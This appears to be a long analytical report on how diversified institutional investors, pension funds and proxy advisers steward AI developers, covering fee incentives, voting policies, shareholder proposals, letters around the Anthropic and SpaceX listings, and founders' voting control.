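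Reading thousands of ballots may also become cheaper. JP Morgan and Wells Fargo have announced that their own AI systems will replace the firms that advised them on votes, according to *AI Stewardship in Motion*, a February 2026 brief by the campaign group Majority Action. The group warns that a system trained mainly on conventional financial measures and past votes may handle risks to the whole market badly.

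Goshen and Hamdani's other complaint is that managers like oil companies that add some wind and solar power, because a green fund can then justify holding them. Many managers sell funds with an environmental or social label, and promise that these funds will do good and still keep up with the market. That is hard to do without oil companies in a year like 2022, when energy shares in the S&P 500 returned 57% and the index lost 19%. The hedge fund Third Point wanted Shell to split into a green company and a fossil fuel company, and other hedge funds made similar demands at the energy company SSE and the commodities group Glencore. All three campaigns failed, and Goshen and Hamdani find it odd that the big managers supported none of them. But they admit that nobody knows which structure is better, so the managers may have disagreed with the hedge funds.

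The same temptation exists with AI. Suppose a fund with a "responsible" label leaves out the seven large AI-related companies that make up a fifth of MSCI World. If those seven stocks rise 50% in a year and the rest of the index rises 10%, the index returns 18% and the fund returns 10%. A manager who fears that result has a reason to accept a developer's published safety policy without asking many questions.

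Goshen and Hamdani conclude that large investors should put their lobbying power behind regulation instead, though lobbying has the same free-rider problem.

### Funds with different holdings and horizons

As Condon pointed out, one manager's funds can have conflicting interests. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, imagined an emissions cut that takes $1 trillion off the value of oil companies and adds $1.2 trillion to the value of all other companies. He estimated the effect on the twenty index funds with the largest stakes in Exxon, all run by BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street. State Street's $411.5 billion S&P 500 fund would gain $2.6 billion, but its $25.3 billion energy fund would lose $4.2 billion. Overall, State Street's funds would lose money even though the market would gain.

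Tallarita's results depend heavily on which companies benefit. When he assumed that large companies gain proportionally less than small ones, most of the twenty funds lost.

Fees can make the conflict worse, because specialised funds usually charge more. Suppose a manager has $1 trillion in a world index fund that charges 0.05% a year and $50 billion in an AI fund that charges 0.5%. A safety measure raises the value of the world fund by 0.1% and lowers that of the AI fund by 1%. The clients together gain $500 million, but the manager gains $500,000 a year in fees on the world fund and loses $2.5 million a year on the AI fund.

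American law requires the manager to serve each fund's investors separately, so the manager should vote the AI fund's shares against the measure and the world fund's shares for it. In practice, though, one central office has usually decided all the votes. Condon thinks this helps, because a central office can vote for the good of all the funds combined and a legal challenge is unlikely. Tallarita replies that investors in the energy fund would notice and leave, and might sue. Tallarita also argues, in *Fiduciary Deadlock*, that the only way out of such conflicts is to stop putting the portfolio ahead of the individual company.

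The three big managers have since begun to split their voting teams in two, and each team has its own policy, according to *The Big Three Shift Approach to Stewardship*. This makes Condon's hope of one office voting for every fund less realistic. It doesn't fully solve Tallarita's problem either, because BlackRock's new team is for active funds, and a technology index fund and a world index fund would presumably still share the other team.

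Tallarita also objects that index funds discount the distant future too heavily. To avoid $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100, a fund that owns 1% of the economy would pay between $1 billion and $2 billion now at a discount rate of 2% to 3%, but no more than $55 million at the stock market's rate of 7%. The discount rate matters much less for a disaster that could happen soon. If the $1 trillion loss were ten years away, the fund would pay $5.1 billion at 7% and $8.2 billion at 2%.

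His point about geography applies more directly to AI. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but provide only 8% of the revenues of companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. An engineered pandemic that killed mostly people in poor countries would therefore cost these funds relatively little.

The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine replies to Tallarita that BlackRock will probably do something about climate change even if governments don't. Tallarita worries that this belief could do harm, because voters who expect fund managers to solve the problem may be less willing to accept costly regulation. In *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, Rose (2024) questions whether diversified investors would want their index fund managers to practice this kind of stewardship at all, given the practical obstacles and the other tools available.

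### Pension funds keep the whole gain

Condon puts more hope in pension funds and endowments. According to ECGI, she thinks they should consider doing more about climate risk even if it lowers their short-term returns. She adds that trustees may not favor members who will draw their pensions soon over those who will draw them much later.

An asset owner has a much better reason to act than a manager. If a pension fund with $500 billion in shares helps raise prices by 0.1%, its portfolio gains $500 million. The manager in the first example, though twenty times as large, earned only $5 million a year. Other investors benefit from the pension fund's work too, but its own gain is enough to pay for a serious campaign.

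Public pension funds also don't have to compete for members. A teacher who dislikes her fund's campaign usually can't take her pension to a rival. (A commercial provider such as Scottish Widows, a British life insurance and pensions company, does have customers to win.)

Pension funds also have to plan decades ahead, because a fund that admits a 25-year-old today may still be paying her in 65 years. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.5% a year, the chance of one within those 65 years is about 28%, compared with about 2.5% within the next five.

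Still, trustees and staff don't receive the gain themselves. If the board judges its investment staff against a market index, the staff get no credit for making the whole market rise. They may also struggle to make the case for action internally. In Sustainable Investor's *A New System for Stewardship*, an article that predates the current debate about AI, Maria Nazarova-Doyle of Scottish Widows says pension funds are stuck because they believe that risks to the whole economy matter but can't easily put a number on what those risks cost the fund. It is even harder to estimate what the risk of an AI catastrophe costs a fund.

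Even large pension funds have limited time for each company. CalPERS, a pension fund for Californian public employees, voted on more than 102,000 resolutions at over 10,500 meetings in 2025 and held talks with 368 companies, according to its *Proxy Voting & Corporate Engagement Update*. But it does act on risks it takes seriously, and that year it opposed 412 directors over their oversight of climate risk.

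Small funds have the least to spend. San Francisco's public employee fund has $33 billion and Vermont's has $7 billion, according to Pension Policy International's *US pension funds to target directors over AI oversight failings*. A 0.1% rise in share prices would bring them at most $33 million and $7 million. That would pay for some work on AI, but neither fund has enough votes to expect its own campaign to raise share prices across the market.

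### Giving asset owners more say

Asset owners can change a manager's incentives through the mandate, the contract that sets out what the manager must do with their money. Suppose a pension fund has $50 billion with the manager and pays an annual fee of 0.05%, or $25 million. That is five times what the manager earned from raising the whole market by 0.1%. If the fund makes work on AI safety a condition of staying, the manager has a strong reason to do it. The fund could also pay for the work directly. Raising its fee to 0.051% would give the manager another $500,000 a year. But a client who opposes such campaigns can also threaten to leave if the manager runs them.

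Pass-through voting is more direct. It lets clients decide how the manager votes their part of a pooled fund, usually by choosing from a list of policies. A pension fund could then vote for safety audits even if its manager preferred to support the board. Ordinary savers would probably use this less, since a 0.1% gain on $10,000 is only $10. The manager would also control fewer votes when meeting privately with a company's directors.

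Much depends on which voting policies investors can choose from. The Shareholder Commons used to complain that proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how investors should vote, resisted recommendations based on a whole portfolio because they didn't know whether their clients were diversified. Glass Lewis, one of the two largest advisers, plans to let clients choose among four sets of recommendations from September 2027, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Glass Lewis Invites Comment On Proposed ‘Four Perspectives’ Proxy Voting Research Model* (2026). These range from one that gives most weight to a company's financial performance to one that gives most weight to sustainability across the whole portfolio. A universal owner could choose the latter without writing its own policy. Glass Lewis will keep its standard policy for the 2027 season, a year longer than Majority Action expected.

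In pooled stewardship, several funds share one team. If ten pension funds with $200 billion each in shares split the cost of the ten specialists, each would pay $500,000 a year. The team would cover its cost if it raised share prices by 0.00025% a year. Investors already do something similar on climate through the coalition Climate Action 100+, in which CalPERS leads the work on 20 companies. Pooling makes expertise affordable for small funds, but funds can still refuse to pay their share, and competition law may limit what members can demand together.

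### AI in voting policies

Majority Action reviewed the voting policies of the 25 largest American asset managers and the 25 largest American public pension funds and found no explicit mention of AI in any of them. For the managers, this is roughly what one would expect from the fee arithmetic. Yet in a survey of 800 institutional investors that Majority Action cites, 96% were actively investing in AI-related opportunities.

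The large pension funds had the most to gain, so their silence fits the theory less well. The first American public funds to adopt such language were San Francisco's and Vermont's, which are much smaller. In Europe, Norges Bank, Railpen and Legal & General have published expectations on AI, even though Legal & General is a manager that competes for clients. Majority Action thinks broader fiduciary rules and the EU's AI Act explain part of the difference between Europe and the United States.

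The San Francisco and Vermont policies also have little to do with universal ownership. San Francisco may vote against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused "material harm to shareholders", but will generally not base votes on the issue without a material incident. Vermont's test is similar. Both funds treat AI as a risk to the company itself. If a developer's model damaged power companies and hospitals but left its own shareholders unharmed, neither policy would clearly call for a vote against the developer's directors.

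CalPERS has since gone further, adopting a rule in April 2026 that it may withhold votes from directors "where there is evidence of failed and/or insufficient oversight of AI-related risks" (Ervine 2026). The rule doesn't require shareholders to have already lost money, so CalPERS could use it before a disaster, but it doesn't specify which risks count. CalPERS also plans to support some shareholder proposals on AI reporting and oversight. Dunshee lists these among CalPERS's priorities on the workforce and human rights, which suggests that CalPERS is more concerned about jobs than catastrophe.

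The biggest managers moved the other way on stewardship in general. BlackRock and Vanguard put more weight on financial materiality in their 2026 guidelines and made their wording less prescriptive, according to Cooley's *Key Updates in BlackRock's and Vanguard's 2026 US Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026). *BlackRock Investment Stewardship's Updated Guidelines*, by Goldberg, Sasfai and colleagues, explains that BlackRock now says it generally supports the recommendations of boards and management, and that it chose neutral language to avoid seeming to influence companies' decisions. State Street now expects companies to disclose less about sustainability, according to Weil's *Updated for 2026 Proxy Season*. These managers could still vote for an AI safety proposal that they considered financially important to the company, but they are unlikely to ask a developer to give up profit to protect their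 other holdings.

There was little sign by October that the 2027 season would be different. ISS, the other large proxy adviser, surveyed 141 investors and investor organisations, and 112 companies and other respondents, before revising its standard policy. Mondaq's *ISS STOXX Governance Announces Results Of Annual Global Benchmark Policy Survey* lists main findings on directors' independence, executive pay, reporting frequency and risks to nature, but none on AI. ISS planned to announce its final changes in late November or early December, for shareholder meetings from 1 February 2027.

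## What investors have asked of AI developers

Some investors have pressed companies on AI despite these weak incentives, but most have used the mildest tools. Publishing a list of expectations takes almost no effort and puts little pressure on a company. Private meetings, joint statements, shareholder proposals and votes against directors apply progressively more. An investor may have the most leverage just before a company first sells shares to the public, because the company wants the money and doesn't have it yet.

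### Published expectations

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its view of responsible AI in 2023. NBIM holds boards accountable for AI and wants companies to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems. It also expects "effective human oversight and control", extra controls on systems that could do particularly severe harm, and regular independent audits, according to the extracts in *AI Stewardship in Motion*.

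NBIM asks companies for much the same things a universal owner would ask of an AI developer. It wants them to reduce risks to "business, people and society", so harm that a company never pays for counts too. But the wording is so general that it covers both a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and a model that could help somebody make a pathogen. A developer couldn't tell from it how much safety would satisfy NBIM.

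Legal & General, a British asset manager, issued its expectations the same year. It wants each company to make a named director or committee accountable for AI and to educate the board about AI risks at least once a year. Companies exposed to high-risk AI systems "should consider" outside assessments, so a company that considered one and decided against it would still comply.

Railpen, the railway workers' pension manager, calls itself a universal owner. Its *Achieving effective AI governance*, written with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability, contains a framework for judging companies on their governance, strategy, risk management and public reporting. Railpen limits the framework to short- and medium-term risks because it considers the long-term ones "virtually unknown". Railpen promises to monitor the long-term risks and raise them with companies as they develop.

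Railpen's examples of financial damage are also mostly of companies harming themselves. Google's shares fell 9% in a day, losing about $100 billion in value, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error, and OpenAI was fined €15 million for mishandling personal data. An investor who owned only Google would worry about Bard's mistake at least as much as a universal owner would, and perhaps more, because some of the business Google stood to lose would have gone to other companies in the universal owner's portfolio.

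Expectations carry no penalty by themselves. They make a difference only if the investor goes on to use them in meetings and votes.

### Private meetings

In late February 2026, New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli wrote to 100 companies in the state's pension fund and asked them to be more open about how they use AI. They included Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but also Walmart. DiNapoli was worried about the effect on employees, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul, DiNapoli want more information on AI’s threat and benefits to the* (2026), so he approached the AI developers as employers.

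CalSTRS, which invests for Californian teachers, spoke to executives at 18 companies in 2025 about AI and jobs in industries such as retail, restaurants and healthcare. Connecticut's pension funds have been asking companies how AI is affecting their workers. *AI Stewardship in Motion* describes both efforts as mainly information-gathering.

The asset manager Federated Hermes concentrates on companies other than the AI developers. It scores companies on how responsibly they handle AI, and focuses its meetings on small and medium-sized firms that make application software. It says it chose them because smaller companies offer better access to their managers, and because software firms decide how AI reaches customers and what safeguards come with it. This approach makes sense if the worry is bias or poor use of customers' data, but a software firm that rents a model from Google can't repair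 a dangerous flaw in the model or stop a thief from copying it.

In April 2026, what investors should ask for was still an open question. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on 60 interviews and on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. The roundtables covered what real-world aims and actions investors could pursue, and what would help them do it.

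Most of the participants worked in stewardship teams that deal with listed shares. These teams could meet Google, Meta or Microsoft as shareholders, but they had little standing with several of the most important developers, because SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were not listed at the time.

### Joint statements

The largest joint effort is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that scores large companies on their social and environmental conduct, convenes it, and the asset managers Amundi, Fidelity International, Boston Common and Candriam lead the investors. It started in September 2022 with 32 investors and 12 civil society groups, which concentrated on 44 companies, according to PRI (2025). By November 2025 it had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in assets, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap*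 (2025). (That figure presumably includes bonds, property and everything else the investors manage, so it overstates how many votes they have at technology companies.)

Since 2024 the coalition has asked companies to publish four things:

1. Ethical principles for developing, deploying and buying AI.
2. Strong governance and oversight of AI.
3. Evidence of how the company applies its principles, including in individual products and services.
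4. Assessments of AI's impact, especially on human rights and in high-risk uses.

With World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor Statement on Ethical AI* (2024), the coalition also extended its campaign to 200 companies.

Companies have made the most progress on the easiest demand, which is to publish ethical AI principles. When the coalition began, only 20 of 150 digital technology companies, or 13%, had done so, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI*. By early 2026, 38% of major technology companies had. But none of them disclosed the results of a human rights impact assessment, as Sustainable Investor's *News in Brief* reports. Disclosing those results is riskier for a company than publishing principles, because an assessment could reveal that its product harms people.

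It is also unclear how much investors contributed to the rise from 13% to 38%. ChatGPT came out two months after the coalition began, and the EU later adopted its AI Act, so technology companies had other reasons to publish AI principles.

In October 2026 a coalition of investors with more than $11 trillion in assets set out joint expectations on AI governance. Caldecott lists the subjects as published principles and policies, board oversight, evidence of implementation and assessments of impact. Both the subjects and the assets match those from 2024, so this was presumably the same coalition. Caldecott considers the statement important but notes that it avoids the issues on which investors disagree. For example, it doesn't cover whether developers should release their best models openly, or who should pay when AI replaces workers.

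Broad wording probably helps get dozens of investors to sign. But a developer could publish principles, appoint a board committee, document its procedures and assess its effect on human rights, and still train a model it can't control.

Investors have jointly said even less to governments. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for PRI, attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva and found the investment community largely absent from the stage. They want investors to give policymakers evidence about AI risks and to help shape regulation.

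### Shareholder proposals

A shareholder proposal makes a company's other shareholders take a position. Most proposals in the United States are only requests, so the board can ignore the result, but a large vote against their advice may embarrass directors.

In *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Makinde and Lee count about 55 AI-related proposals that shareholders filed in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025. Both work for SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that files such proposals itself. The four main themes they found were human rights (the most common, with 14 proposals), misinformation, disclosure of how companies use AI, and the environment. Loss of control and the misuse of dangerous models were not among them.

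| Company and year | Request | Filed by | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Annual report on misinformation from generative AI | Open MIC and Arjuna Capital | 53.6% independent |
| Alphabet, 2024 | The same | Open MIC and Arjuna Capital | 45.7% independent |
| Microsoft, 2024 | The same | Open MIC and Arjuna Capital | 21% overall |
| Netflix, 2024 | Report on AI use, board oversight and ethical guidelines | AFL-CIO, a union federation | 43.3% |
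| Apple, 2024 | The same | AFL-CIO | 37.5% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | SHARE | 37.7% independent, 14.3% overall |
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on meeting climate goals while building data centres | Majority Action | 20% |

Independent support leaves out the votes of founders and other insiders, so it can be much higher than total support. In Alphabet's 2025 vote, more than a third of independent votes favoured the proposal, but only about a seventh of all votes did. If all insiders voted against it, they cast about 62% of the votes. At Meta, even a majority of independent votes couldn't pass the proposal on misinformation, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

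Microsoft has no such founder, so its 21% is roughly comparable with the independent figures for the other two. Outside shareholders therefore supported this proposal much less at Microsoft than at Alphabet or Meta. Perhaps they saw misinformation as a problem mainly for companies with large social media and video platforms.

Shareholders voted on 18 AI proposals across all companies in 2025. According to *AI Stewardship in Motion*, eight won more than 20% of the independent vote, and five of those won more than 30%. The 2017 climate proposals that Condon discusses did better, averaging 41%. The largest American managers, which hold many of the independent votes, have no published policy on AI that would lead them to support these proposals.

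A proposal can also succeed without a vote. In 2024 the AFL-CIO withdrew its requests for AI transparency reports at Disney and Comcast after reaching agreements with both companies. Its proposal at Netflix won 43% of the vote, but the board was not required to act on it.

For the 2027 season, SOC Investment Group, which campaigns on labour rights and AI, has filed proposals asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to report how much revenue their AI products bring in and how much they would need for a competitive return on their investment. The group's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks to society, but these four proposals are about whether the companies are wasting their shareholders' money.

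That question matters less to a universal owner than to an investor who holds only one of the four. Suppose Meta overspends on chips by $10 billion and Nvidia keeps half of that as profit. A fund that owns 1% of both companies loses $100 million at Meta and gains $50 million at Nvidia. Its net loss is $50 million, half that of an investor with the same stake in Meta and none in Nvidia.

### Votes against directors

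Under its 2025 voting policy, Railpen would consider voting against the director responsible for oversight if there is evidence of "egregious social impact" from AI and of inadequate AI governance by the company.

Railpen's policy goes further than those of San Francisco's and Vermont's pension funds, which apply mainly when a company's own shareholders are harmed. For example, Railpen could vote against an Alphabet director whose carelessness let hackers use Google's models to shut down hospitals, even if Alphabet's share price didn't fall.

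Railpen's policy works less well for a near miss. If a developer lost control of a model for a day and shut it down before it did any damage, there would be no egregious social impact to punish. The rule CalPERS adopted in April 2026 suits this case better because it requires only evidence of poor oversight. This difference matters for catastrophes, because a fund that waits until the harm has happened may be unable to vote afterwards.

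Investors can also write to a board before they vote, as SOC Investment Group did to Nvidia's board on 20 November 2026. The group told the directors that their complacency couldn't continue and called for significant changes in how the board works. Nvidia mostly supplies chips to AI developers, so a better board there would improve the safety of AI models only indirectly.

### Pressure before a listing

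Two developers went public in 2026, and pension officials wrote to both. On 14 May, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine, DiNapoli and CalPERS chief executive Marcie Frost, who together represented more than $1 trillion in assets, objected to SpaceX's reported governance plans. They warned that the structure would favour management more than any other brought to the American market at that scale (NYC Comptroller, 2026). Elon Musk still firmly controlled the votes when SpaceX listed four weeks later.

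While that letter was about shareholders' rights, Levine's October letter to Anthropic had much more to do with safety. He sent it to Dario Amodei on the 14th, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»*, and the press had it the next day. He asked Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. In a passage quoted in CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*, he wrote that the company should work on these risks rather than "proceeding headlong with its IPO".

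Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down a month earlier, and Levine replied that a company should show the same prudence about "the timing of an IPO".

The city's pension funds pay retirement benefits to more than 750,000 people and held $330 billion at the end of August. Only about $7 million of that was exposed to Anthropic, through private equity. But the city tracks the Russell 3000 index, so its funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index, a spokesperson told Agence France-Presse, whose report was carried by Daily Sabah.

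This explains why Levine acted before the listing, but his position was weak. Before an IPO, a fund that picks its own shares can threaten not to buy. The city couldn't, because it had promised to follow an index, and Anthropic knew the city would end up with its shares anyway.

Levine warned that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could sharply lower Anthropic's share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). For a universal owner, damage to the rest of the portfolio is the bigger worry. Even if the city held its entire $330 billion in an index fund with 0.1% in Anthropic, its stake would be only $330 million. An incident that took 1% off the rest of the portfolio would cost the city $3.3 billion, ten times as much as losing that whole stake.

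The same reasoning raises doubts about asking for a delay. Postponing the IPO would have kept Anthropic's shares out of the city's funds, but the other companies in those funds would have remained exposed to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could have kept training new ones with private money. A delay would reduce the danger only if the lack of new money slowed Anthropic down or if the company made its models safer to get Levine's support. A listed company also has to disclose more and gives outsiders at least some votes, which a universal owner might find useful.

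Anthropic responded to Levine, apparently only by talking to him. On 16 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) relayed a post on X saying that the company had opened a line of communication with him. 金融界 also reports that Levine said he had been in touch with the company. Neither report mentions any concession.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the same access as an employee. This was the first step in carrying out a promise Anthropic had made in September, before Levine wrote, although the timing makes it look like an answer to him.

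Levine repeated his warnings in November with more emphasis on shareholders' rights, according to Al Bayan. His two concerns could conflict. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that it might slow or stop development if the risks outgrew its safeguards. Shareholders with more power could push a reckless board to be careful, but they could also stop a board from slowing development if doing so would reduce profits.

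On 21 October, SOC Investment Group also urged three of Anthropic's underwriters, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, to postpone the IPO, and on 10 November it advised pension funds to be cautious about buying the shares. SOC says its criticism of the AI listings concerns the companies' operations and governance. The banks went ahead with the listing.

People outside the investment industry have also warned investors about catastrophe. More than 80 researchers, executives and academics, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless for trying to be the first to build AI that improves itself. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed it, told people considering Anthropic's IPO to think twice before risking the lives of their loved ones, according to UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic’s IPO*.

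### Which harms the demands address

Universal owner theory predicts that diversified investors will press companies over the harm they cause to the rest of the portfolio. Few have done so on AI. The table sorts investors' demands by their main concern. Harm to workers, users and other people needs its own row because much of it never affects the value of a portfolio.

| Main concern | Demands |
|---|---|
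| Harm to the company or its own shareholders | SOC Investment Group's proposals for 2027 and its letters on the listings; the joint letter to SpaceX; Legal & General's expectations; Levine's November warning |
| Harm to workers, users and other people | The coalition's statements; the letters and meetings about jobs; proposals on human rights, misinformation and transparency; NBIM's expectations |
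| Harm to the rest of the portfolio | Railpen's voting policy; Majority Action's proposal at Amazon |
| Catastrophe | Levine's October letter |

Some of these demands could go in more than one row. NBIM's expectations on human control and severe risks would also apply to a catastrophe, and Levine's October letter was partly about the share price. But only a few demands belong in the last two rows under any reasonable sorting.

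Even the third row has little to do with dangerous models. Majority Action asked how Amazon would meet its climate goals while building so many data centres. Railpen's policy lists discrimination, misinformation, privacy, emissions and job losses. A developer could do well on all of these issues and still fail to stop someone from stealing a model that is good at hacking power grids.

Demands in the first two rows may still lower the risk of catastrophe. The independent audits that NBIM wants could uncover a dangerous model, whatever NBIM's reasons, and would cost little compared with a delay. A human rights assessment of Google's advertising, by contrast, wouldn't show whether its models can help design a pathogen.

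The list doesn't seem to be short because investors are unconcerned. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams report that 66% of respondents to a poll at a PRI event in London thought AI risk had at least as much downside potential over the next five years as climate risk. Attendees probably worry more than the average investor, and they may have been thinking of job losses or a stock market crash rather than a pandemic. Still, they are the people one would expect to make demands about catastrophe.

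The subjects of shareholder proposals also depend on who files them. The AFL-CIO represents workers and SHARE campaigns on many social issues, so they naturally file proposals about transparency and human rights. No comparable group has made catastrophic AI risk a regular subject of shareholder votes, as campaigners did with climate change.

Many investors may not have decided what they want from developers. At PRI's annual conference in October, Caldecott heard a lot about investors calling for AI policies but very little about what those policies should contain. He and his colleagues have since published fifteen questions for investors, five of them about the most advanced models. A fund that decided developers should submit to independent audits, for example, could request them from Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and now from Anthropic.

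## How much influence shareholders have over AI developers

A pension fund can ask Alphabet, Meta or Anthropic for independent audits, but it can't force them to agree, even if every other outside investor supports the request. The founders of each company own between 9% and 13% of its shares but control most of the votes.

### Who controls the votes

Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic stock, elects four of the company's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three and vote on general matters such as shareholder proposals. But Anthropic's seven co-founders run Founder LLC, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

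The founders also own ordinary shares. Each kept about 240 million after the November listing, and these carry another 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven founders therefore have about 61% of the general vote together. At the offer price of $83, their shares were worth about $139 billion, or roughly 9% of the company.

People who bought shares in the listing have far less say. Their 980 million shares are about 13% of the ordinary shares and carry between 6% and 7% of the general vote. An index fund that owns 1% of those 980 million shares has about 0.07% of the vote.

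The trust doesn't answer to shareholders either. Its trustees choose their own successors and can renew their one-year terms without limit. They can replace directors but can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* A founder-controlled board committee can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments, according to Harvard law professor Jesse Fried in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). If the founders prevailed on that seat, the trust would have a free choice of only three of the seven directors. Fried thinks the recent changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company works.

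If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' special share, according to the news site Libnanews. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Changing the board would still take them time, because it would switch to staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

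The founders of Meta and Alphabet control their companies through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while ordinary Class A shares carry one. Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its shares, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta*. At Alphabet, Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Together they own less than 11% of the company, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc.* BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Alphabet discloses, has 2.5% of the votes.

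Elon Musk has dominant voting control of SpaceX and therefore of xAI. OpenAI is private, so most pension funds have no vote there. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors. In a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

### The most votes a proposal can get

Alphabet's meeting of June 2026 shows how low the ceiling is for a proposal that the founders oppose:

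1. Class B shares carried 8.36 billion of the 14.18 billion possible votes, or 58.9%. If all of them opposed a proposal and everybody else voted for it, it would get 41.1%.
2. Many outside shareholders didn't vote, and some savers who own shares through a broker gave no instructions. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on each proposal.
3. Without the Class B votes, that leaves 4.01 billion. Even if every one of them supported the proposal, it would get only 32.4%.

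Investors asked Alphabet to give every share one vote, but the proposal failed with 31.1% of the votes in favour. If all Class B holders opposed it, about 96% of the other votes supported it. The 96% is an estimate because Alphabet doesn't publish results by class of share, and it would be a little lower if some Class B holders voted in favour.

| Company | Founders' share of votes | Ceiling if everybody votes | Ceiling at the 2026 turnout |
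|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 52.7% | 41% | 32% |
| Meta | 61% | 39% | 34% |
| Anthropic | About 61% | 39% | No meeting since listing |

Meta (2026) reported that 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares were represented at its May meeting, so Class A holders had about 34% of the votes present.

Persuading a founder can be more useful than winning over thousands of shareholders. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has one vote in Founder LLC, and any four can normally decide how it votes. Those four could pass a proposal without outside support. At Alphabet, a proposal that Brin supported and Page opposed would need only slightly more than half of the remaining votes.

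Some AI proposals would fail even without founders' votes. The four proposals explicitly about AI at Alphabet's 2026 meeting would all have lost even if Class B votes hadn't been counted. The most popular, on oversight of the data used to train AI, would have received an estimated 37.6%. By contrast, Zuckerberg's votes probably defeated the 2024 proposal on misinformation at Meta.

A company may also make a change before the vote. Investors asked Alphabet to write AI oversight into its audit committee's charter, and the board replied that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The committee more likely resulted from a lawsuit than from the proposal, because Alphabet had agreed earlier in 2025 to set up such a committee to settle pension funds' claims over its antitrust problems. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* nevertheless counts this proposal as the only one that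 led the company to act.

### Whom the founders are protected from

Founder control is bad for a universal owner if the founders want to move faster than she does. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, says of Anthropic that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". Founders also tend to have most of their wealth in one company, so they lose a lot when it adopts a costly safety measure. At the offer price, each Anthropic co-founder had about $20 billion in the company. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, but a higher share price would also give the charities more money.

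For years, Meta resisted outside shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and they had no way to make Mark Zuckerberg listen. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

Founder control can also protect a company that wants to be careful. If an ordinary company delayed a product for safety reasons, a hedge fund could campaign for new directors who would speed things up. Such a campaign could not succeed at Anthropic, because outside shareholders can't elect any directors without the founders. When Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next training run in November, he didn't have to worry about losing a vote over it.

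The protection works just as well for a founder who wants to take more risks. Anthropic at least has a trust whose members don't profit from its shares, while investors in Meta or SpaceX have to rely on one person's judgment.

Even a board with full authority may be unable to stop a developer. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it supplied the company's cloud computing and offered jobs to Altman and his staff, so the directors risked being left with no employees. The same could happen at Anthropic, where employees owned roughly 15% of the equity before the listing and would lose money if a cautious board held back a profitable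 model.

For now there is little reason to think ordinary shareholders would run Anthropic more safely than its founders do. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader there, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and few of the managers asked about the company's governance. He thought putting safety before profit might deter some of them. Few of the demands investors have made of AI developers so far concern catastrophe. The case for equal voting rights is stronger at Meta, where the founder has rejected demands that most independent shareholders supported.

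### Pressure through suppliers

No founder holds a majority of the votes at Microsoft, Nvidia or Amazon. Diversified funds could in principle win shareholder votes at these companies and use the companies to influence the AI developers that depend on them for chips, computers and money.

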